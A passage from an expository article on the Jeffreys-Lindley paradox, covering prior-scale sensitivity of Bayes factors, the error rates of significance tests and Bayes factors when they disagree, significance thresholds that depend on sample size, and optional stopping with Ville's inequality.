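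*The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* proves that for any z above 1 or below −1, B01 crosses 1 at exactly one prior scale, τ. The earlier break-even formula gives this scale if τ²/s² replaces n. B01 favours the alternative at smaller scales and the null at larger ones. For example, with 50 observations and a z of 2.0, B01 crosses 1 at a τ of 0.99 standard deviations. Setting τ to 0.8 gives a B01 of 0.83, while setting it to 1.5 gives 1.47. With 5,000 observations and a z of 1.96, the crossing falls to 0.09. A τ of 0.05 then gives a B01 of 0.62, while a τ of 2 gives 20.7.

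The reversal in the first example is minor, because 0.83 and 1.47 are both negligible evidence. The second is more serious. But at a z of 1.96, no normal prior centred on the null can give a Bayes factor of more than 2.1 to 1 against it, so the reversal is always from weak evidence against the null to possibly strong evidence for it. Results with a larger z are also harder to reverse. At a z of 3 with 100 observations, tau would have to exceed nine standard deviations for the Bayes factor to favour the null. Lovric, who wrote the paper, nevertheless thinks this dependence on the prior makes Bayes factors less suitable as default measures of evidence.

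### Scales that shrink with the sample

If researchers collect large samples because they expect small effects, as Bartlett suggested, tau could shrink in proportion to one over the square root of n. A given z would then mean the same thing at every sample size.

Wagenmakers and Ly object that a prior whose width is a fixed multiple of the standard error can never give strong support to a true null. When the estimate falls exactly on the null value, B01 is the square root of 1 + τ²/s². If tau is always three standard errors, B01 is therefore 3.2 at every sample size. As the sample grows, the alternative becomes more like the null, and the data cannot separate them. Jeffreys thought that a theory of testing must allow any clearly stated hypothesis to gain acceptance on a moderate amount of evidence, and this prior rules that out for the null.

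Bartlett's reasoning also applies only if a researcher chose the sample size with an effect in mind. A city's birth register has 98,451 entries because that many children were born there, so its length is no evidence of how far the share of boys might be from a half.

Fowlie (2020), in *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, looks for a fixed prior that would make B01 independent of the sample size and finds a density proportional to 1/|μ|, where μ is the departure from the null value. This density gives a departure between 0.01 and 0.1 the same probability as one between 0.1 and 1. Its total mass over all possible departures is infinite, so Fowlie cuts it off at a smallest and a largest departure.

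For the births, suppose the cut-offs are 0.1 and 10 percentage points. B01 is then 0.59. With the same z, B01 would be 0.52 for a quarter as many births and 0.77 for four times as many, while the value under the uniform prior would rise from 9.6 to 38. B01 is this stable only while the estimate stays well inside the cut-offs. With a hundred times as many births, the same z would correspond to a departure of 0.036 points, which the alternative excludes, and B01 would be about 60,000.

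Fowlie concludes that the paradox can be delayed but not avoided, since no proper prior treats all scales alike. The delay may be enough in practice if no realistic experiment could detect a departure near the lower cut-off. Unlike a shrinking prior, this one also lets support for a true null build up, but only once the data are precise enough to rule out the smallest departures that the alternative allows. Fowlie suggests thinking of the test as a choice between zero and an effect of the size that the prior favours. On this reading, a B01 of 24 for the births means only that the share is much more likely to be exactly a half than to differ from it by tens of percentage points.

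### Lowering the prior odds as the prior widens

Another response keeps tau large and changes the prior odds. Robert proposed in 1993 that the null's prior probability should depend on the scale of the alternative, so that widening the prior would no longer favour the null. The resulting probabilities were close to p-values. Lovric reports that by 2011 Robert had abandoned this solution as "flawed from the measure-theoretic angle".

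Bartlett's effect also arises when a narrow distribution takes the place of the point null. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2026) studies clinical trials that borrow information from earlier patients. The prior for the control group mixes a narrow distribution based on the old data with a wide one, in case the old data do not apply. If the weight on the narrow part stays fixed while the wide part becomes extremely wide, the analysis borrows fully from the old data, however badly the new patients' results contradict them.

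Ratta and colleagues show that the effect disappears if the prior odds on the narrow part are inversely proportional to the spread of the wide part's predictions. In their example, the narrow part's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.112 as the standard deviation of the wide part grows eightfold. The trust placed in the old data then changes with the new results in almost the same way at every width. The wider prior also reduces the rate of false positives from 99% to about 6% when the old and new control groups differ by an absurdly large amount.

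In that setting the weight is partly a tuning parameter, and Ratta and colleagues propose choosing it by asking clinicians which control result would leave them evenly divided about the old data. The prior probability of a point null, however, is supposed to be a belief. In the births example, an analyst who began with even odds on the null would have to lower its prior probability to about 4% to offset a change in tau from 0.02 to 0.5.

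Whether that is reasonable depends on why the prior became wider. If the analyst has thought of new ways for the share to be far from a half, and still finds small departures as credible as before, the alternative should become more probable because it covers more possibilities. If the analyst is only less sure how large a departure would be, the null is no less credible than before. For example, a physicist can keep believing that the photon has no mass while being unsure what its mass would be if it had one.

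### Plotting B01 against the prior scale

Since no single scale suits every reader, many statisticians recommend showing the result for a range of them. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) notes that reporting guidelines regularly emphasise such a sensitivity analysis. For a large sample, the plot needs only z, s and the formula for a normal prior. It is best to put tau on the horizontal axis in the units of the parameter, so that readers can judge which values are realistic, and B01 on the vertical axis. Both axes should be logarithmic, with a horizontal line at 1. The birth counts give these points:

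| tau, in percentage points | B01 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 24 |

Every curve of this kind starts at 1, because an alternative with a tau of zero is the same as the null. If z is above 1, the curve falls to its lowest point at tau = s × √(z² − 1), crosses 1 again further to the right, and then rises in a straight line, with B01 doubling each time tau doubles. If z is below 1, the curve never dips, so B01 favours the null at every tau above zero.

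The analyst should mark the range of realistic scales on the plot, and should choose it before looking at the curve to avoid picking the scale that gives the preferred answer. *baymedr* suggests reporting the lowest and highest Bayes factors in the range. For the births, a range from 0.5 to 2 percentage points gives Bayes factors from 0.32 to 0.98, so the evidence against an even chance is at most about 3 to 1. The evidence would favour an even chance by more than 3 to 1 only with a tau above 6 points.

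An analyst who wants a single Bayes factor can average over several scales, but must average 1/B01, the support for the alternative. With equal weight on scales of 0.3, 2 and 50 points, this gives a B01 of 0.66, whereas averaging B01 directly would wrongly give 8.4. The 0.3-point scale has the most influence because it predicted the counts best.

For models without a simple formula, *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) refits the model at each prior standard deviation and plots the resulting Bayes factors. The refitting can take a lot of computing time. When the centre of the prior is also in doubt, the plot should vary the centre too. In the births example, moving the centre from 0.5 to 0.512 at a standard deviation of 0.002 changes B01 from 0.33 to 27. For this, Berger and Sellke suggested a contour map with the prior's mean on one axis and its variance on the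 other, so that readers could find the result for their own prior.

Franck and Gramacy develop the same idea in *Assessing Bayes factor surfaces using interactive visualization and computer surrogate modeling* (2018). They use a statistical approximation to fill in the map when each point is slow to compute. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) warns that such maps can be hard to interpret in common tests, and recommends instead reporting the Bayes factor over a class of priors, usually as a curve against the standardised effect size expected under the alternative.

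## How often each verdict is wrong when they disagree

A prior under the alternative is also a forecast of how large real effects are. If the forecast is accurate, we can use it to calculate the chance of a result in the disputed range, where the significance test rejects the null but the Bayes factor favours it, and the share of those results that come from true nulls.

In a hypothetical set of 20,000 studies, each with 10,000 observations, the null is true in half. In the other half, the real effects follow the unit-information prior, so their typical size is one standard deviation of a single observation (σ). The test and the Bayes factor disagree when z is between 1.96 and 3.03 in either direction. This happens in 4.8% of the studies where the null is true, or 476 studies. Real effects usually push z much further out, so only 0.86% of the studies with real effects fall in this range,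 or 86 studies. True nulls therefore account for about 85% of the 562 disputed results. A reader who always sided with the Bayes factor would be wrong in about 15% of these cases, and one who always sided with the test would be wrong in about 85%.

| Sample size | Chance of a disputed result if H0 is true | Chance if H0 is false | Disputed results as a share of all tests | Share of disputed results from true nulls |
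|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 4.1% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 0.86% | 2.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 4.9% | 0.36% | 2.6% | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0% | 0.14% | 2.6% | 97% |

These shares are averages over the whole range. With 10,000 observations, 94% of the results at a z of 1.96 come from true nulls, but only 50% of those at the upper end of the range do. *Significance level and positivity bias as causes for high rate of non-reproducible scientific results?* (2014) gives a similar example for ordinary significant results, in which wrong rejections make up at most about 2.5% of all a researcher's results but about 18% of those with p-values between 0.032 and 0.05.

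The shares also depend on how often nulls are true. If only one null in ten were true, 38% of the disputed results at 10,000 observations would come from true nulls. Assigning equal prior odds does not settle how often nulls are true. Jeffreys wrote in 1935 that such odds mean only that we do not know whether the null is true in the case at hand, and imply nothing about how often it is true in any real or imaginary population.

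If journals published only significant results, the 85% would stay the same, because every disputed result is significant. But disputed results would make up 5.4% of published results, compared with 2.8% of all results.

### When real effects are small

Now suppose the real effects are much smaller but both tests are unchanged. With 10,000 observations and a typical real effect of a hundredth of σ, real effects produce disputed results 13% of the time. Only 26% of disputed results then come from true nulls, so the Bayes factor with the unit-information prior is wrong about the other 74%.

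The next table again uses a sample size of 10,000 and equal numbers of true and false nulls. Real effects follow a normal distribution centered on the null value, and their typical size is its standard deviation. A mistake is either rejecting a true null or accepting a false one. The last column gives the mistakes from using a Bayes factor whose prior scale matches the real effects.

| Typical real effect | Share of disputed results from true nulls | Mistakes, 5% test | Mistakes, B01 with unit-information prior | Mistakes, B01 with matching prior |
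|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 85% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.3σ | 63% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| 0.1σ | 37% | 10.2% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.03σ | 19% | 26% | 33% | 25% |
| 0.01σ | 26% | 44% | 49% | 42% |

At this sample size, the two verdicts are equally likely to be wrong on disputed results when real effects are typically about 0.18σ, or 2.7 points on the test-score scale, which has a standard deviation of 15 points. A disputed result probably comes from a region with no difference if regions that differ from the national average usually differ by more than this, but the difference is probably real if they usually differ by less. The threshold is about 0.8σ for 100 observations and 0.028σ for a million.

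In the bottom row, the 5% test is right about most disputed results, but it misses 83% of the real effects and so makes mistakes in 44% of all studies. The matching Bayes factor makes only slightly fewer mistakes, by rejecting the null at any z above 1.18. When real effects are about as small as the standard error, a strict 5% level is a poor way to keep the total number of mistakes low.

### Effects that shrink with the sample

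In the first table, the typical real effect was the same at every sample size. Bartlett suggested, however, that researchers collect large samples when they expect small effects. If they always choose the sample size so that real effects are typically 6.4 standard errors, the typical effect is 0.64σ in a study of 100 observations, 0.064σ in one of 10,000 and 0.0064σ in one of a million. True nulls then account for 45% of disputed results at 100 observations, 28% at 10,000 and 20% at a million. The significance test therefore becomes more reliable in the disputed range as samples grow, whereas in the first table it became less reliable.

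With effects of this size, the 5% test also makes the fewest total mistakes at every sample size. A fixed threshold therefore suits a field where sample sizes depend closely on the size of the effects under study.

### The rule that makes the fewest mistakes

Jeffreys proved the general result behind these comparisons in *Theory of Probability*, first published in 1939. Suppose that the null is true half the time, and that when it is false, the parameter's values occur with the frequencies given by the prior. Then rejecting the null when B01 is below 1 and accepting it when B01 is above 1 gives the fewest total mistakes.

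The proof is short. Let f₀(z) be the probability density of z if the null is true, and let f₁(z) be its density under the alternative, averaged over the prior. A rule divides the possible values of z into a rejection region R and an acceptance region A. With equal numbers of true and false nulls, the proportion of mistakes is

½ ∫ f₀(z) dz over R + ½ ∫ f₁(z) dz over A

Each value of z contributes to only one of these integrals, adding ½f₀(z) if the rule rejects there and ½f₁(z) if it accepts. The total is smallest when the rule takes the smaller contribution at every z, so it should reject exactly where f₀(z) is less than f₁(z), which is where the ratio B01 = f₀(z)/f₁(z) is below 1. Jeffreys reached the same answer by moving the cut-off slightly and noting that, at the minimum, the mistakes gained and lost must balance.

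In the 20,000 imaginary studies, the 5% test makes 500 false rejections and misses 156 real effects. Deciding at a B01 of 1 reduces the false rejections to 24 but raises the missed effects to 242, so total mistakes fall from 656 to 266. All of the improvement comes from the disputed range, where deciding by the Bayes factor avoids 476 false rejections but misses 86 more real effects.

Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, call the derivation completely rigorous and "a fairly convincing argument against p-values". The argument is convincing only to the extent that the prior matches the world, which Jeffreys did not claim. He expected the prior to give the fewest mistakes at first, and thought experience might later change the prior probabilities and the critical value.

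Jeffreys did argue that, whatever the distribution of real effects, the threshold for z has to rise with the number of observations, because correcting the prior would multiply the critical value of B01 by a factor that does not depend on that number. For example, if real effects are typically 0.1σ, the best threshold for z is 2.16 with 10,000 observations and 3.03 with a million. He concluded that a fixed p-value limit cannot give the fewest mistakes. This holds if the distribution of effects stays the same as samples grow, but not if effects shrink as samples grow.

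According to *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels* (2013), DeGroot's 1975 textbook also recommended minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates, but proved the result only for two exact hypotheses. Averaging the alternative over its prior turns it into a single prediction, so the same proof applies. Fowlie's *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors* (2021) uses this step to prove that, at any given Type I error rate, a test based on the Bayes factor has the highest average chance of detecting a real effect. The average is weighted by the prior, which a frequentist can treat as a statement of how much each effect is worth detecting.

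Fowlie's result does not favour either side in the disputed range. For a normal mean and a normal prior centred on the null value, B01 always falls as z moves away from zero. The significance test and the Bayes factor therefore rank results in the same order and differ only in their cutoffs.

### Bernardo's objection

Even when the total error rate is low, mistakes can be frequent for particular effects. Bernardo raises this objection to the Bayes factor, which he says tends to support a false null when the true value is only a few standard errors away. In *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2009), he finds it hard to accept a method "known to produce the wrong answer under specific, but not controllable, circumstances".

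Bernardo proposes a different test, which rejects the null when the expected discrepancy between it and the true model is too large. For a normal mean, this discrepancy is (1 + z²)/2. He gives the natural logarithm of 100 as an example of a cut-off, which corresponds to a z of 2.87. The next table shows how often each test would miss a real departure from the null. The Bayes factors use the unit-information prior.

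| True departure, in standard errors | 5% test | Bernardo's test | B01, 10,000 observations | B01, 1,000,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 97% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 48% | 81% | 85% | 96% |
| 3 | 15% | 45% | 51% | 76% |
| 4 | 2% | 13% | 17% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 10% |

No test detects departures of about one standard error well. Even an analyst who knew the direction in advance would detect only 26% of them with a test at the 5% level. The difficulty of detecting small departures is a much weaker defense of the Bayes factor at three standard errors, where a two-sided 5% test misses 15% of real departures and the Bayes factor misses half or more. For any fixed number of standard errors, the Bayes factor's miss rate approaches 100% as the sample grows.

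However, the departures also become smaller. With a million people, three standard errors is only 0.045 points on the test-score scale. Jeffreys accepted that a retained null may be slightly wrong, and answered that "no significance test asserts it as certainly right".

At 10,000 observations, Bernardo's own test misses nearly as many real departures from the null as the Bayes factor does. Its miss rates do not get worse in larger samples, but Cousins points out that it is as inconsistent under a true null as any other test with a fixed cut-off. With the cut-off at 2.87, it rejects 0.4% of true nulls however large the sample.

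Bernardo has a stronger argument against counting mistakes at all. Cousins reports that Bernardo and Rueda called the loss function behind the Bayes factor "simplistic". That function treats missing an effect of 0.01σ as just as bad as missing one of 1σ. The mistake totals in this section have the same defect, so they overstate the practical harm of the wide prior when all the real effects are tiny. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Robert, Chopin and Rousseau grant that the paradox may be upsetting but decline to discard the Bayes factor over it.

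### Are conflicts rare?

Jeffreys expected opposite decisions to be very rare. Wagenmakers and Ly quote his 1937 remark to Fisher that the two of them would disagree only "once in a blue moon", and that both would then be a bit doubtful. That year he knew of only one case, from astronomy, in which the choice of criterion would have changed the decision. In the 1948 edition of *Theory of Probability*, he reported that he had applied his tests to many problems that others had analysed with Fisher's, and had not yet found one where the decisions differed.

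His expectation is reasonable for disputed results as a share of all tests if real effects are large. In the first table, disputed results never exceed 3% of the total. With 10,000 observations and real effects of 0.03σ, they would make up 12%. The prior can therefore be checked against a collection of studies. If well over 5% of the results from samples of about 10,000 were disputed, neither true nulls nor effects from a unit-information prior could explain that share, and many of the real effects would have to be small. Jeffreys noted in 1938 that results in the disputed range should be rare under either hypothesis, and that when one occurs "some third alternative may suggest itself".

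The overall rarity offers little reassurance to someone who already has a p-value of 0.03 from a large sample. Under the unit-information prior, every p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 is in the disputed range when the sample has more than about 750 observations.

Surveys of published tests mostly show a milder kind of disagreement. In the best known, from 2011, Wetzels and colleagues compared p-values with default Bayes factors for 855 t-tests from psychology. The two measures almost always favoured the same hypothesis but often differed on the strength of the evidence. Aust and colleagues drew on this collection and a later one for their 704 t-tests, and found that the p-values suggested considerably stronger evidence against the null than the Bayes factors did. In their 39 comparisons of proportions, the p-value alone had no clear relationship to the Bayes factor.

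A p-value of 0.01 can produce both kinds of disagreement, depending on the sample size. Aust and colleagues calculate that with 50 observations it gives odds of 3.65 to 1 against the null, which agrees with the test but is weaker evidence than many readers would expect. With 10,000 observations it gives odds of 3.63 to 1 in favour of the null, which contradicts the test. Aust and colleagues also compare textbook labels for p-values, such as "strong" for 0.001 to 0.01, with similar labels for Bayes factors. The two sets of labels agree well only at about eight observations.

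Small experiments can produce few reversals. In a comparison of two equal groups, the effective sample size is a quarter of the total number of people. Under the unit-information prior, a p-value of 0.03 therefore favours the null only when the study has more than about 420 people, and a p-value of 0.01 only when it has more than about 3,000. So the near absence of reversals among psychology's t-tests is weak evidence that reversals are also rare in population registers or very large online experiments.

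## Setting the significance threshold to the sample size

In a large sample, much of the conflict comes from keeping alpha at 5%. Neyman and Pearson left the choice of alpha to the investigator and showed only how to find the test with the smallest beta for that alpha. Neyman wrote in 1957 that the level should depend on "quite a few circumstances" that differ between problems, and Lakens (2019) quotes him to argue against always using 5%. Jeffreys had made a similar point in 1938. He called rejecting a true null an evil that we accept only because we need some way to detect false ones, so we may use a stricter threshold when it would still let us detect them.

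### Pearson's example

In a 1953 comment that Wagenmakers and Ly reproduce, Egon Pearson thought it "quite legitimate" to lower alpha as the sample grows. He considered a true mean 0.4 standard deviations from the null value. If the standard deviation is known, a 5% test detects this departure 43% of the time with 20 observations and 98% of the time with 100. Pearson asked whether an investigator could "well afford to sacrifice some of this additional power" to reject fewer true null hypotheses.

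One way to do this is to choose the cut-off for z that makes alpha + beta as small as possible. Moving the cut-off outwards lowers alpha and raises beta, and the total is smallest where the two changes cancel. If δ is the expected z, here 0.4 × √n, the best cut-off for a two-sided test is very nearly

δ/2 + 0.69/δ

| Sample size | Best cut-off for z | Alpha | Beta | Alpha + beta | Alpha + beta, 5% test |
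|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.34 | 18% | 26% | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 1.66 | 9.7% | 12% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 2.17 | 3.0% | 3.4% | 0.064 | 0.071 |
| 200 | 2.95 | 0.32% | 0.34% | 0.0066 | 0.050 |
| 400 | 4.09 | 0.004% | 0.005% | 0.00009 | 0.050 |

With 400 observations, the 5% test detects practically every departure of this size, so almost all of its errors are false rejections. Raising the cut-off to 4.09 reduces the total error rate more than 500-fold. With 25 observations, the same rule raises alpha to 18%, because the 5% test would miss almost half of the real effects. The 5% level is the best choice only at about 78 observations.

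The improvement depends on the assumed effect. The best cut-off is a sample mean of about 0.2 standard deviations, half the assumed effect, so the test usually misses effects smaller than 0.2. With 400 observations and a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the 5% test would detect the effect 52% of the time and the stricter test only 2%.

An investigator who runs studies of different sizes can reduce both kinds of error at once by varying alpha with the sample size. The textbook chapter *Hypothesis Testing* gives the general result that using one level for different sample sizes is inadmissible, meaning that some other choice of levels is better. For example, if half the studies have 25 observations and half have 400, and real effects are always 0.4 standard deviations, an alpha of 5% in every study gives an average beta of 24.2%. Using 9.9% in the small studies and 0.01% in the large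 ones lowers the average alpha slightly, to 4.96%, and the average beta to 18.1%.

Jack Good published an example, suggested to him by Golde Holtzman, that shows without using priors how a fixed significance level can lead to an absurd conclusion. In a simplified version by Wagenmakers and Ly, a bag holds ten balls, some white and some black, and the null hypothesis is that five are white. In 19,000 draws with replacement, 9,690 balls (51%) are white. The p-value is 0.006, so a test at the 1% level rejects the null. But the closest alternative is six white balls, which would give about 60% whites, and the observed count is about 10¹³⁵ times less probable under that alternative than under the null. Wagenmakers and Ly note that a frequentist could answer by using a different test statistic, such as the likelihood ratio between the two nearest compositions. That answer works for the bag, but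 most parameters can take values arbitrarily close to the null.

### Minimising a weighted sum of errors

When the size of the effect is unknown, an investigator can average beta over the possible effects. The investigator can also give the two errors different weights, minimising

λ × alpha + average beta

where λ is the seriousness of a false rejection relative to a missed effect. Lindley studied weighted sums of this kind in the 1953 paper on which Pearson was commenting, when he was still a frequentist. The biostatistician Jerome Cornfield (1966), in *Sequential Trials, Sequential Analysis and the Likelihood Principle*, used them to attack what he called the α-postulate, the belief that all hypotheses rejected at the same level have equal evidence against them.

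Jeffreys's minimum-mistakes result, which counts both errors equally, carries over to unequal weights if the test rejects when B01 is below 1/λ. The reason the cut-off rises with the sample can also be seen directly. Suppose the cut-off is c and the investigator moves it outwards by a small step h, on both sides. This reduces alpha by 2h times the height of the normal curve at c, which is exp(−c²/2)/√(2π). It also increases average beta, because the test now misses real effects whose z falls inside the two new strips. If the distribution of real effects has density g near the null value, z has a density of about g × s there, so average beta rises by 2h × g × s. At the best cut-off, the weighted gain equals the loss:

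λ × exp(−c²/2)/√(2π) = g × s

With s = σ/√n, solving for c gives

c² = ln n + 2 ln λ − ln(2πg²σ²)

Under the unit-information prior the last term is zero, so c² is ln n + 2 ln λ. With 10,000 observations, the best cut-off is 3.03 if both errors count equally (λ = 1) and 3.46 if a false rejection is four times as serious as a missed effect (λ = 4). With a million observations, these cut-offs rise to 3.72 and 4.07. The weight λ affects the cut-off at every sample size, but the cut-off increases with sample size only because of the ln n term.

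This growth is much slower than in Pearson's example, where the cut-off rises in proportion to √n. Pearson's example has no real effects smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, so raising the cut-off in a large sample misses almost no real effects. A smooth distribution always includes some effects close to the null value, and a strict cut-off misses them.

*A New Look at Bayesian Testing* proves logarithmic growth under the assumptions that the model is regular, the prior is smooth with a positive and finite density at the null value, and the relative loss from the two errors does not change with the sample size. A prior that excludes values near the null can change the rate of growth, as Pearson's single effect does. For a Cauchy prior with a scale of one standard deviation and equal losses, the paper's cut-off for z rises from 1.43 with 5 observations to 2.25 with 100 and 3.46 with 100,000,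 while the p-value at the cut-off falls from 0.15 to 0.0005.

The paper concludes that Lindley's paradox results from the missing logarithm, and that neither framework is deficient. The mathematics supports the first claim. It shows that a fixed alpha is a poor way to minimise average error, but not that every investigator should want to minimise it. The paper describes the frameworks as serving different goals.

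### A conflict between two frequentist aims

Wagenmakers and Ly use the weighted sum of alpha and beta to state the paradox in purely frequentist terms, without assigning a probability to any hypothesis. One investigator fixes alpha at 5% and minimises beta, while another minimises the weighted sum with a fixed weight. If the sample is large enough and the test statistic is just above 1.96, the first rejects the null and the second retains it.

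The equation for c implies that, under the unit-information prior, the first investigator's cut-off of 1.96 is best only if λ is about 6.8/√n. A missed effect would then have to be 15 times as serious as a false rejection with 10,000 observations, and 146 times as serious with a million. These ratios are the values of B01 for a result exactly at the 5% threshold. An investigator who keeps alpha at 5% therefore acts as if false rejections mattered less and less as the sample grows, which few people would defend as a deliberate policy.

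A reviewer told Wagenmakers and Ly that a frequentist cannot average beta over unknown effects, because a frequentist assigns those effects no probabilities. But the weights in the average can instead represent how much the investigator wants to detect each effect, as in Fowlie's result. The investigator can also avoid averaging by choosing a single effect, as Pearson did, and the cut-off then rises even faster as the sample grows.

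Jeffreys also commented on Lindley's 1953 paper. He wrote that the logarithm in his own tests allowed for selection, while in Lindley's it allowed for the expense of new factory equipment that would bring little benefit. He added that we should expect similar results because the costs and the prior enter the calculation only as a product. Lindley replied that his ideas were much closer to Jeffreys's than he had thought. In 1957 Lindley published the paradox, which reverses the calculation by fixing alpha and letting the posterior probability change.

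### Rules for everyday use

*Blending Bayesian and Classical Tools to Define Optimal Sample-Size-Dependent Significance Levels* (2019) argues that researchers can keep the p-value if they make the significance level depend on the sample size. It chooses the level that minimises a weighted sum of alpha and beta. Other rules need less calculation, but they give very different levels for the 98,451 births, where z is 2.27 and the p-value is 0.023. The last column of the table shows how often each test would fail to detect a difference if the true share of boys were 50.5%.

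| Rule | Alpha for the births | Cut-off for z | True share of 50.5% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 5% | 0.05 | 1.96 | 12% |
| Fixed 0.5% | 0.005 | 2.81 | 37% |
| 1/√n | 0.0032 | 2.95 | 43% |
| Standardised p-value below 0.05 | 0.0016 | 3.16 | 51% |
| B01 of 1 under a default prior | 0.0008 | 3.36 | 59% |
| Smallest alpha + beta for a share of 51.2% | 0.0001 | 3.86 | 76% |

Only the fixed 5% test rejects an even chance. All six tests would detect the ordinary share of 51.2% more than 99.9% of the time, so the stricter levels noticeably reduce power only against smaller departures from an even chance.

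**Good's standardised p-value.** In 1982, Good proposed converting every p-value to the one that would carry similar weight in a sample of 100. The documentation of an R function, *p_standardized*, gives the formula

standardised p = p × √(n/100)

A p-value of 0.05 from 200 observations becomes a standardised value of 0.071. For the births, the standardised value is 0.74, which is far from significant. Standardised values can exceed 1, so they are not probabilities.

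Good's formula implies an effect size, although none appears in it. The shortcut B01 ≈ 3 × p × √n makes B01 about 30 times the standardised p-value, so Good's rule behaves much like a Bayes factor with a unit-information prior. Good's rule rejects the null slightly more readily. A result exactly at its threshold has a B01 of 1.5 for 100 observations and 2.1 for the births, so the rule can reject a null that the Bayes factor mildly favours. The reference size of 100 is also a convention, and the R function lets the user change it. The births result would become significant with a reference size above about 22,000.

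Naaman (2016), in *Almost sure hypothesis testing and a resolution of the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, sets alpha to n^(−p), where p is greater than one half. Alpha must therefore be below 1/√n, which is 0.0032 for the births. With probability one, these tests make only a finite number of errors as observations accumulate. Naaman proves that two-sided tests with a fixed level have a positive probability of making infinitely many errors.

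This guarantee holds for an effect of any size, as long as the size stays the same as the sample grows. But it is little help in choosing alpha for a particular sample. An exponent of 1 has the same long-run guarantee as one just above a half, but for the births it gives an alpha of 0.00001 and a cut-off of 4.41. The test would then fail to detect a true share of 50.5% about 90% of the time.

The psychologists Maximilian Maier and Daniel Lakens offer two methods for choosing alpha, the significance threshold, in *Justify Your Alpha* and an accompanying R package. The first minimises or balances the two error rates for a chosen effect. *Introduction to JustifyAlpha* (Lakens and Maier, 2025) gives an example with two groups of 64 people, in which a difference of half a standard deviation and no difference are equally likely beforehand. In 2,000 such studies, an alpha of 5% leads to about 50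 false rejections and 200 missed effects, or 250 errors. Raising alpha to 10% gives the smallest total, 222 errors, with 100 false rejections and 122 missed effects.

The best alpha depends on the other assumptions. If a false rejection is four times as serious as a missed effect, alpha falls to 3.3%. If the alternative is instead four times as probable as the null, alpha rises to 25%. Lakens and Maier also show how to choose alpha and the sample size together. If the two errors are equally serious and the two hypotheses equally probable, an average error rate of 5% requires 105 people per group and an alpha of 4.7%.

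Whether the births are significant depends on the departure that the analyst wants to detect. If it is the ordinary surplus of 1.2 percentage points, the best alpha is 0.01%, and the births are not significant. If it is half a point, the best alpha is 7%, and the births are significant. The result changes at about 0.67 points. The choice of effect size therefore matters as much here as the prior scale does for the Bayes factor, though it may be easier to discuss because it is a single number in the units of the study.

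The second method is for researchers who cannot specify an effect or its prior odds. *Justify Your Alpha* acknowledges that costs and priors are hard to specify. The method sets alpha to the p-value at which a default Bayes factor equals 1, so that a significant result always favours the alternative. With a Cauchy prior of scale 0.707, alpha is 0.046 for two groups of 100, barely different from the usual 0.05, and 0.0008 for the births. These thresholds depend on the default prior, which assumes that large departures from the null are plausible.

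The simplest change is to replace 0.05 with 0.005 everywhere, which makes the births non-significant. But with any fixed level, including the five-sigma rule in particle physics, the paradox returns once the sample is large enough. Under the unit-information prior, a p-value of exactly 0.005 favours the null once there are more than about 2,600 observations. With 98,451, B01 at that p-value is 6. A fixed level of 0.005 also makes small studies miss more real effects, and in Pearson's example with 25 observations, it would miss 79% of them.

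Spanos, an econometrician, objects that lowering alpha as n grows can "alleviate" the large-sample problem but does not "address" it. He would instead assess, after the test, which departures from the null the data support. Lowering alpha does leave part of the problem unsolved, because a rejection at any level does not show how large the departure is. Even with the cut-off at 3.86, a share of 50.7% is significant in a city of this size.

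### Sampling until a result is significant

The error rates so far assume that the investigator fixes the sample size in advance. Someone who keeps checking the data and stops at the first significant result will reject far more true null hypotheses. With a 5% test and equally spaced checks, the chance of a false rejection is 19% after 10 checks and 37% after 100.

With no limit on the sample size, an investigator who keeps adding data and testing at the 5% level has a 100% chance of eventually getting a significant result, even if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the investigator checks after 100 observations, then 10,000, then a million, and so on. At each check after the first, 99% of the data are new, so the values of z are almost independent. Each has about a 5% chance of passing the threshold, so in an endless series one eventually will. The same argument applies to any fixed threshold,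 although a stricter one usually takes longer to cross.

Lindley derived this result from the law of the iterated logarithm. By that law, the highest peaks of z under a true null grow slowly, roughly as √(2 ln ln n), which is 2.3 at a million observations and only 3.3 at 10¹⁰⁰. A cut-off that grows like √(ln n) rises faster than these peaks, so z eventually stops crossing it, which is also why Naaman's tests make only a finite number of false rejections. These tests are only partly protected against early stopping, however. With an alpha of 1/n² and a first check at 100 observations, the chance of ever rejecting a true null is at most about 1%, because the alphas from all the checks add up to that much. With an alpha of 1/√n, the sum is infinite and so sets no limit on that chance.

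If the null is true, the probability that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches k to 1 is at most 1/k, however often the investigator checks the data. For example, no stopping rule can produce a Bayes factor of 20 to 1 against a true null more than 5% of the time.

In the proof, 1/B01, the support for the alternative, is treated as a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, and under a true null its expected value after the next observation equals its present value. For example, in a coin test with the uniform prior, 1/B01 is still 1 after one head. A second head raises it to 4/3, because two heads have a probability of 1/3 under the alternative and 1/4 under the null. A tail instead lowers it to 2/3. A fair coin makes these outcomes equally likely, so the average is 1. The probability that the money ever reaches k is at most 1/k, because otherwise a gambler who stopped there would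 expect to finish with more than 1, which is impossible in a fair game where money never becomes negative. This result is called Ville's inequality.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- The null must specify the distribution of the data completely. If it leaves something unknown, such as the standard deviation, the bound generally holds only on average over the null's prior for that quantity.
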